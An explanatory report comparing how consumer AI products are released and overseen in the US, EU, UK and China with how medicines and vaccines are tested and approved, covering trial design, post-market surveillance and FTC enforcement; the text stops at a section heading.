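# Safety testing and approval of consumer AI before release, compared with medicines and vaccines

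## Does anyone have to approve an AI product before the public can use it?

Consumer AI products are the chatbots, companion apps, image generators and assistants that the public uses directly. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, no authority has to approve such a product before people can use it. The company that makes it decides when it is ready. The maker of a medicine or vaccine, by contrast, must show an authority that the product is safe and that it works, and get the authority's approval, before selling it.

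Exceptions depend on the use, the place and, since the summer of 2026, national security. Software meant to diagnose or treat disease counts as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI devices so far fall into the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) moderate-risk class, which generally requires review before sale. A chatbot that only provides health information needs no prior approval, which Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, welcomes as good for consumers. In China, a company needs state approval before opening a chatbot to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use.

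The national-security exception has no settled rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. Ten days after the order was signed, the government barred all foreign nationals from two systems made by the developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to only about 20 approved customers at the government's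 request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Whether this amounts to approval is disputed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that it does in all but name. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The government did keep a product from the public for more than two weeks. But it acted case by case, over cybersecurity, and the episode involved a handful of the most capable models, so most consumer AI was unaffected.

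### The rungs of control

Governments can control a product without requiring approval in six ways, which can be ranked from loosest to strictest.

Voluntary testing is the lowest level. A maker lets somebody examine the product, or hands over its own evidence, without being legally required to. For instance, a company that considers a food ingredient "generally recognized as safe" may send its reasoning to the FDA but doesn't have to. The next level is disclosure, where the maker must tell buyers certain facts. Most packaged food in the United States must carry nutrition information, but the FDA explains in its consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* that it does not approve the label before the food goes on sale. Under registration, the maker gives an authority its name and a list of what it makes. Companies that make elastic bandages register with the FDA, which warns that registration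 "does not denote approval".

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its own product meets a legal standard, and the authority checks afterwards, if at all. American cars go on sale on this basis. Conformity assessment by an outside body is stricter. In the EU, a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such work, must examine the design of a new model of gas cooker before it can go on sale. The strictest system is pre-market approval, where an authority itself must review the evidence and approve the product. New vaccines need this approval. FDA experts judge the results that the manufacturer submits, but the FDA does not develop the vaccine or run the trials.

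Some procedures fall between notification and approval. The maker of a new infant formula must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it, and the agency can object, but it does not issue an approval. A procedure's name can also mislead. The James Madison Institute argues that China's registration process for AI turned into licensing, and the reasoning is sound. If an authority can refuse to register a product, and nobody may sell it unregistered, registration is a form of approval. Authorisation does not always mean that a product is safe, either. A new cigarette needs FDA authorisation, but the legal test concerns the health of the whole population, including non-smokers, and the agency says that no tobacco product is safe.

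General chatbots face some of the lightest requirements. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary and covers only the most capable models. The EU puts chatbots in a "limited risk" class with transparency duties, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and lending, including testing before market access, but has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Britain has no general AI law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* traces this to a March 2023 white paper that left AI to the existing regulators.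 A minister took a similar position in February 2026, telling Parliament that the great majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What a crash test does and does not do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs cars with dummies in them into walls, but these crash tests do not license a car for sale. Cars are still often given as the example of a product that the government tests before people may rely on it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, contrasts AI with cars by describing NHTSA's crash tests.

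A carmaker in the United States certifies for itself that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover features ranging from brake hoses to roof strength. NHTSA does not issue approval stickers or certificates, according to its *OVSC Mission*. The carmaker does not have to crash-test a car before certifying it. SEMA, a trade association for makers of car parts, tells its members that they need a reasonable basis for certifying a product, and that engineering analysis or computer simulation can provide it.

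The government tests cars later, once they are on sale. Each year NHTSA picks vehicles at random, buys them from ordinary dealers so that they are the same as what customers get, and sends them to independent laboratories. If a car fails, the maker can inspect the results and question the laboratory staff. Engineers then decide whether there is strong evidence of a breach. If there is, and the maker doesn't announce a recall, the case can go to a public hearing and a final ruling.

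The five-star ratings that buyers see come from a separate programme. It combines one frontal and two side crash tests with an assessment of how easily the vehicle rolls over, and it gives consumers information beyond what federal law requires, according to NHTSA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement*. For model year 2024, the vehicles on NHTSA's list for these tests made up about 86% of the new fleet, so a car can be sold without being on the list.

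Requiring chatbot makers to certify their own products, as carmakers do, would be much stricter than the current system in the United States. A carmaker certifies that its cars meet dozens of detailed standards, and a federal agency buys cars to check whether they comply. The maker of a general chatbot has no federal safety standard to certify against.

### The model and the product

A model is the trained AI system. A product is what a person uses, which includes the model and its instructions, filters, interface and marketing. One model can be used in many products. Fable 5, for example, is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and Anthropic had pitched it as the safer of the two. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers resume using Mythos 5, the more powerful version, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had built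 for everyone else, stayed switched off. So the decision depended on who would be using which version.

A model's test results do not automatically apply to a product built on it. The product can be safer, because a filter can stop a dangerous answer that the model alone would have given. It can also be less safe. If a company instructed a thoroughly tested model to play a devoted boyfriend and advertised the app to teenagers, a parent could learn very little about that app from the model's results.

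Products also change after release. TechInformed, reporting on a November 2025 meeting of the FDA's outside advisers about AI for mental health, noted that the model, the prompts and the safety layer can each change. A version tested in January may no longer exist in March. Anyone who checks a product before release therefore has to specify exactly what the check covers and for how long.

### Safe, effective and fit for purpose

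A product is safe if the risks of using it are low enough to accept, and effective if it does what its maker says it does. A sugar pill is safe but will not cure an infection. Many cancer drugs are effective but also poisonous, and regulators approve them because the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who take them. A product is fit for purpose when it is safe enough and good enough at its intended use for the people who will use it. The intended use is what the maker says the product is for, which is hard to apply to general chatbots because their makers offer them for almost anything.

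To find out whether a homework chatbot helps 13-year-olds learn, researchers would need to give it to some pupils and not others, then test both groups some weeks later without it. Better homework would be weak evidence, because the chatbot may have written it. The researchers would also need to count confident wrong answers and material unsuitable for the age group.

Suppose a man with chest pain asks the same chatbot whether he should worry. A high average score on medical questions offers little reassurance, because a chatbot can score well and still miss the rare emergency that kills someone. Testers would need to use the vague, incomplete descriptions that real patients give, and check whether the chatbot sends urgent cases to hospital and whether those patients go. The results would also have to hold across ages, languages and illnesses. The FDA's advisers discussed this as "generalizability",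 along with safety and effectiveness, according to the National Law Review. How much the software decides also matters. The law firm Steptoe writes that the first language model for patients to pass FDA review did so because its maker kept the model out of decision-making.

The last example is a widow who talks to the chatbot every evening for company. Most of what she says has no right answer against which to score the chatbot's replies. Testing would have to run for months and cover her loneliness, her contact with other people, and what the chatbot does if she mentions suicide. Choosing a comparison is also hard. Much research on mental health chatbots compares people who used one for a few days with people who used nothing. The psychiatrist John Torous called that only a "useful starting point" in remarks to the FDA's advisers, reported by Law360. He suggested comparing the chatbot with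 a bot that talks about the weather, or with a mindfulness app. Such comparisons help because almost any friendly distraction might cheer up a lonely person for a few days, and if the chatbot were compared with nothing, all of that improvement would be credited to it.

None of these three bodies of evidence can replace another. If an authority were to approve a chatbot, it would have to specify which uses it was approving.

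### Tests for catastrophe and tests for consumers

When the news reports that a government has tested a new model before its release, it usually means tests of whether the model could enable catastrophic misuse, such as helping somebody break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The American executive order covers only hacking. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to fall under the voluntary framework. The EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models cover more risks. The European Commission lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

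Consumer-safety tests would show how a product affects the people who use it, including how often it gives bad medical advice and how it responds to children. They need different methods from misuse tests. In a misuse test, an expert plays the attacker and tries to get as much harmful help from the model as possible, and a single success can be alarming. A consumer test needs large numbers of ordinary people asking ordinary questions, because the aim is to find out how often things go wrong.

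A product can pose little large-scale risk and still harm individual users, or the reverse. The small model inside a talking toy may be useless to a hacker but still tell a child something dangerous, while a model that finds software flaws like an expert may be a patient and accurate tutor. When the government limited GPT-5.6 Sol over cybersecurity, parents could not judge from that decision whether the model was good for homework, nor could they have judged it from a wider release. The two kinds of risk can overlap. Manipulation, for example, is on the EU's list of large-scale risks and can also ruin one person's life.

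American consumers can look up a car's star rating for safety, but they can now learn little even from the misuse tests of AI. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

### Who can stop a sale

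Some of the bodies that know most about AI models have no power over their release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, is a research organisation inside a government department. The EU's AI Office has more power. It can demand access to a model for testing, fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's help desk for the AI Act. But the provider does not need prior consent to release the model.

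Other regulators have power over only some products. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, the Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks one-to-one with its user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Many companion apps could meet all three conditions. New Acts passed in 2026 give ministers a way to introduce further rules on chatbots, according to Stephenson Harwood.

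In the table, "afterwards" means that the body can act only once a product is available.

| Body | What it examines | Can it stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA (US) | AI medical devices | Yes, before sale |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Unfair or deceptive practices | Afterwards |
| CAISSI (US) | Frontier models | No |
| NSA (US) | Models' hacking ability | No |
| Commerce Department (US) | National-security risks | Has done, through export controls |
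| AI Office (EU) | General-purpose models | Afterwards |
| National authorities (EU) | Most other AI systems | Afterwards |
| Notified bodies (EU) | Medical devices, some other products | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| AISI (UK) | Frontier models | No |
| Ofcom (UK) | Some chatbots | Afterwards |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (UK) | Medical devices | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public chatbots | Yes, before launch |
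| Private testing firms | Models, usually by agreement | No |

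## How are medicines and vaccines tested and approved?

To get FDA approval for a new medicine, a company must test it in the laboratory, in animals and then in people, and send the agency the results. Most medicines that enter human trials fail. Congress built this system over about sixty years, largely in response to deaths.

### The disasters behind the rules

In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died of tetanus after treatment with diphtheria antitoxin, a remedy that the city's health department made from horse blood. One of the horses had tetanus, and the department had given out that horse's serum without a proper safety test. The next year, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required makers of vaccines, serums and similar products to hold a federal licence and admit inspectors. Ordinary drugs faced no such rule. A 1906 law banned false labels on them but did not require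 testing.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour and appearance of its "elixir" but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not prohibit the sale of untested, poisonous drugs. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object in time, the drug could go on sale, so the system was closer to today's notification rule for infant formula than to approval.

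The Cutter disaster of 1955 was a manufacturing failure. The US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that a huge field trial had succeeded. The vaccine should have contained only killed virus, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus. They caused about 40,000 mostly mild cases of polio, paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. The trial had shown that the vaccine's design was sound, but it could not show whether a particular factory would make later batches correctly. After the disaster, the government tightened its production and testing rules.

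Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries. Women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth to more than 10,000 babies with severe defects, often malformed limbs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug from going on sale by default by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete. Congress responded by amending the drug law in 1962 to require companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. It came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier hearings on drug prices and exaggerated claims, and the thalidomide scandal gave it enough support in Congress to pass.

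### The American route, step by step

A company first studies a candidate drug in cells and animals to learn what it does in the body and at what dose it becomes toxic. This takes 2 to 6.5 years, according to MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people, in an Investigational New Drug application containing the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. The FDA has 30 days to review the application and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the investigators are not qualified. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

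Trials in people run in three phases before approval. The sizes, lengths and pass rates below come from *Step 3* of the FDA's public guide to drug development.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and plan phase 3 | About 33% |
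| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |

If the trials succeed, the company files a marketing application with the full results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a proposed label. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For most entirely new drugs, it then aims to decide on approval within ten months, or six if the drug could be a significant improvement for a serious condition. The agency has agreed on these targets with the industry, but if it misses one, the drug still cannot go on sale until it is approved.

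Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the application. Inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites. The FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it does not have to follow. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong. The company can fix the problems and apply again.

The FDA also approves the wording of the label, which sets out the drug's uses, doses and warnings, and its approval covers only those uses. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote them and must submit new evidence to add one to the label. The company also needs the agency's agreement before making major changes to the formula or manufacturing process. The FDA therefore judges a product with a fixed composition against a short list of claims.

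### Odds, time and cost

About 6 or 7% of drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3, based on multiplying the three FDA pass rates in the table. Those rates are rough and undated. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 reached approval in 2011 to 2020, which is similar. In its data, a larger share of the failures came in phase 2 and a smaller share in phase 3 than in the FDA's.

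Together, the stages take roughly 5 to 15 years. Prasad and Makary (2026), then officials at the FDA, wrote in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the average time to bring a drug to market "easily exceeds 7 years". They put the cost of one pivotal trial, the kind that approval depends on, at $30 million to $150 million. Estimates of the total cost of a new drug range from under $1 billion to more than $2 billion, mainly because they differ in how they count failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years.

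### What counts as proof that a drug works

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. Under the law's definition, this evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. It must also allow such experts to fairly conclude that the drug does what its label says when patients use it as directed.

The controls matter because patients often improve without treatment. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that a trial must separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. Where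 possible, neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who received which treatment.

The researchers also choose the main outcome, or endpoint, in advance, so that they cannot pick a favorable one after seeing the results. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. A company can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as a blood measurement that predicts a clinical benefit. The result must be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and the common threshold is a 2.5% probability that an ineffective drug would do so well. But a very large trial can detect a benefit too small for patients to notice, so the FDA also considers whether the effect is clinically meaningful.

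To be approved, a medicine must be shown to be effective, and its benefits must outweigh its risks for the uses on its label. For vaccines and other biological products, the legal standard is an older phrase, "safe, pure, and potent", but the FDA has long interpreted "potent" to include effectiveness and generally expects the same kind of evidence.

### How Europe and Britain differ

In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses a medicine and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission then grants or refuses an authorisation valid in every member state. At its September meeting, the committee recommended approving 12 new medicines, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2026). This central route is compulsory for many new medicines, including most biotechnology products and cancer drugs, and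 national agencies can license some of the others. Member states authorise the clinical trials, which have all come under a single EU regulation since 31 January 2025, according to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) authorises both trials and medicines. Since 2024 it has had a faster route for medicines that the FDA, the EMA or certain other trusted regulators have already approved. It still makes its own decision, but it relies on the other regulator's assessment instead of repeating all the work.

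These differences may have little effect on how long patients wait. RAPS's *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets* describes a study in which the time from a drug's first clinical trials to a decision to pay for it was similar in four major markets.

### What vaccines add

Vaccines go through the same three phases, but regulators tolerate much less harm from them because most recipients are healthy. A cancer patient may accept a serious risk for a chance of survival, whereas a healthy child might never have caught the disease the vaccine prevents. Vaccine trials also have to be larger, partly to look for rarer side effects and partly because only a few participants will catch the disease during the trial. According to the MSD Manuals, phase 3 vaccine trials can include up to 30,000 people, ten times the FDA's usual maximum for drugs.

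Regulators also look more closely at how vaccines are made. A chemist can usually determine exactly what is in an ordinary tablet, but many vaccines come from living cells or viruses, and a small change in temperature or purification can alter the product in ways that are hard to detect. A vaccine licence therefore depends on the factory and the production process as well as the trial results.

Even after a product is approved, the maker must test each batch for properties such as sterility, purity and potency. The FDA can require the maker to submit the results and samples, and to keep the batch off the market until the agency releases it. In the EU, an official laboratory in a member state tests vaccine batches independently, and in Britain the MHRA's laboratories do so. Batch release is meant to prevent failures like the one at Cutter, where the design was well tested but the factory made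 a dangerous product.

In a public health emergency, the FDA can let people use a product before full approval, under a lower legal standard. The main conditions, according to the FDA's (2020) briefing on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, are that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" against a serious or life-threatening disease, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. For Covid-19 vaccines the agency asked for more, including clear and compelling results from at least one phase 3 trial.

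Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency use authorisation of their Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. Legally, the vaccine was still an unapproved product under investigation. The FDA granted a full licence in August 2021, after reviewing longer follow-up and more evidence that the factory-made doses matched those tested in the trial.

### How a trial arrives at "95% effective"

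The Pfizer-BioNTech trial randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over to two injections, three weeks apart, of either a Covid-19 vaccine or a salt-water placebo. Researchers then counted Covid-19 cases that began at least seven days after the second dose and involved at least one symptom and a positive test. Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

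Vaccine efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevented, compared with what would have happened without it:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with vaccine ÷ rate of illness with placebo)

The rates account for how long researchers watched each group. The vaccine group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years, or 3.6 per 1,000 person-years. The placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222 person-years, or 72.9 per 1,000. Dividing 3.6 by 72.9 gives 0.05, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.95, or 95%. Because the groups were almost the same size, dividing 8 by 162 gives nearly the same ratio.

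With only 170 cases, chance could have shifted the result somewhat. The trial's plausible range was 90.3% to 97.6%, and even the low end is a large effect.

The figure compares the rates of illness in the two groups. About 0.9% of the placebo group were counted as Covid-19 cases, against 0.04% of the vaccine group, so it does not mean that 5% of vaccinated people fell ill. It also excludes infections without symptoms, which the trial's main measure did not count. The calculation used an average of about six and a half weeks of observation per person, so these results could not show how long protection would last. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), a later report on the same trial, notes that there were no data beyond two months after vaccination when regulators first authorised the vaccine.

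### Why rare harms appear only after rollout

A side effect may occur even if a trial finds no cases of it. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if none of *n* people has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each person has probability *p* of a reaction, the chance that none of *n* people has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no cases makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

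The FDA's main safety data on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine covered about 38,000 people, about 19,000 of whom had received the vaccine, with a median follow-up of two months. Even if none of the vaccinated people had a particular reaction, its true rate could still have been 3 in 19,000, or about 1 in 6,300. At that rate, there would be nearly 16,000 cases among 100 million vaccinated people.

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was rarer than that. Investigators in the trial linked four serious events to the vaccine, and none was myocarditis. In 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors in Israel and the United States noticed cases among young men, usually within days of the second dose. In later American surveillance, the rate was roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 second doses for males aged 16 to 24, and much lower for most other people.

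The trial had little chance of finding this. Suppose its vaccine group included 2,000 young men whose risk was 1 in 10,000. There would be an 82% chance of seeing no cases, and a single case would have looked like coincidence. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, researchers would have needed to vaccinate 30,000 young men and give a placebo to another 30,000.

Severe allergic reactions emerged sooner. Two people had them on the first day of vaccination in the UK, according to RAPS's *Thumbs up on Pfizer COVID vax from FDA's VRBPAC*. The reactions were easier to recognise because they began soon after the injection.

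### Surveillance, withdrawal and the Vioxx failure

Regulators keep collecting evidence after approval, which is called post-market surveillance. Companies must report the side effects they learn of, with short deadlines for serious and unexpected ones, and doctors and patients can send in reports too. These reports can reveal a new problem but not how common it is, because many cases go unreported, some reported cases have nothing to do with the drug, and the reports don't show how many people took it. Researchers therefore check suspected problems by using insurance claims or medical records to compare people who took the drug with people who did not. The FDA can also require further trials, known as phase 4.

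If a problem is real, the agency can add a warning, restrict who may prescribe the drug, or withdraw its approval. Formal withdrawal can be slow because the agency must give notice and offer a hearing. Companies usually take a dangerous drug off the market themselves.

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen, but that 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether that was true. The label did not carry a warning about the heart findings until 2002, and Merck did not withdraw Vioxx until September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found about twice the rate of heart attacks,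 strokes and similar events. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

By 2000 the main problem was that nobody had resolved a warning sign that was already visible, though a larger trial before approval might also have helped. Individual reports were of little use because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to blame a painkiller. A few cases of myocarditis attracted attention because the condition is unusual in a healthy 18-year-old. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, instead of negotiating for them.

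### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The biggest change is in the number of trials the FDA requires. After 1962 the agency interpreted "substantial evidence" to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Since 1997 the law has expressly allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results in a related disease or from similar drugs. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced that one trial with such evidence would be the default.

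The agency had been moving toward approval on a single trial for years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, drugs for cancer and rare diseases were already often approved on a single trial, so the new default matters most for common diseases.

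One reason to require two trials is that a useless drug is less likely to pass both by chance. If it has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, it has a 0.06% chance of passing two independent ones. Prasad and Makary accept this but argue that modern drug makers rarely test useless substances, because they know far more about how a drug works before the final trial. They add that a second trial offers no protection if both have a poor comparison group or a dubious endpoint.

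A second trial matters more when fewer of the drugs being tested work. Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach their final trial and 100 of them work, and that a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. One trial would pass 90 good drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs passed would be useless. Two trials would pass 81 good drugs and probably no more than one useless one. But if 500 of the 1,000 worked, a single trial would pass 450 good drugs and only 12 or 13 useless ones. Prasad and Makary are therefore right about drugs with strong earlier evidence, but applying the one-trial default to drugs without it is risky.

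The draft guidance that followed in June 2026 partly deals with this. It generally calls for either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence, and it warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. The FDA can still ask for a second trial, for instance if the first left out age groups that will use the drug. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports concern that even one large, well-run trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for a widespread condition such as diabetes.

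The EMA has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the result is exceptionally compelling. In September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. A company that wants to sell in both markets may therefore still need to run two trials.

Other changes aim at speed:

- In 2025 the FDA began giving priority vouchers to selected products, with the aim of cutting their review to one or two months. By 1 April 2026 it had approved five products under the scheme and turned one down, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*.
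- In February 2026 it proposed a route for treatments tailored to patients with rare genetic conditions, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).
- In June it proposed a faster path to first trials in people. It also clarified how much manufacturing data those trials need, which it expects to save companies 6 to 12 months, according to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026).

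Vaccines have faced more scrutiny over the same period. In August 2025 the FDA limited its approvals of updated Covid-19 vaccines to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that puts them at higher risk. In early 2026 it refused to review Moderna's application for a seasonal flu vaccine, then reversed that decision a day before it announced the one-trial default.

The one-trial guidance was still a draft in early December 2026, and both officials who announced the policy had left their posts. Makary resigned in May. His successor's resignation took effect on 4 December, and Sara Brenner was named the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

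## What does US consumer protection law require of an AI product?

No federal consumer law requires a company to test a chatbot before offering it to the public. Federal law bars companies from misleading customers or harming them unfairly, but agencies usually enforce those rules after a product is in use. Some states have added rules for chatbots that act as companions, and from July 2027 California will require companies to assess the risks to children before releasing one.

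### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The ban covers most industries, so the agency can apply it to AI without a new law. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

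The ban on deception requires limited testing, because a company must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. But it could have sold the same untested chatbot by promising less, whereas a drug company cannot avoid trials that way.

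When the FTC wins or settles a case, it can make the company stop the practice, delete improperly collected data and any models trained on it, and submit to supervision for up to 20 years. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but breaking an existing FTC order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in court.

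An FTC order can require a company to test a product before release. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. Under a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid may not use the technology for surveillance for five years, and must assess any later system, including its accuracy, before using it. The FTC can impose such a duty on an individual company that it has accused of breaking the law. To impose it on every chatbot maker, the agency would need a new law from Congress or would have to write a rule. Writing a rule requires the agency to show that a harmful practice is widespread and to hold hearings, which usually takes years.

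### The FTC's investigations of chatbot makers

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they handle the risks of companion chatbots to children and teenagers. It asked how they design characters, make money from users' attention, and test for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025). Companies must answer such orders, but the FTC uses them for broad studies and can issue them without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, as Lennett (2025) explained in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*.

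In its announcement, the FTC said it wanted to learn "what steps, if any" the companies had taken to evaluate their chatbots' safety as companions. Millions of people were already using these products. A drug company gives the FDA its safety evaluation before launch, in its application for approval.

The agency's 2026 investigation is more adversarial. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported it on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios had first reported the subpoenas in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*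 (2026), Axios's source said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The source also said that the FTC planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products and would later send demands to third-party AI organisations.

The request for marketing materials fits the law, because a safety incident violates the ban on deception only if the company also gave customers a misleading impression of how safe its product was. Otherwise, the FTC would have to show an unfair practice, including substantial injury to consumers. That may be difficult if the incident occurred during the company's own testing.

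### The Consumer Product Safety Commission and software

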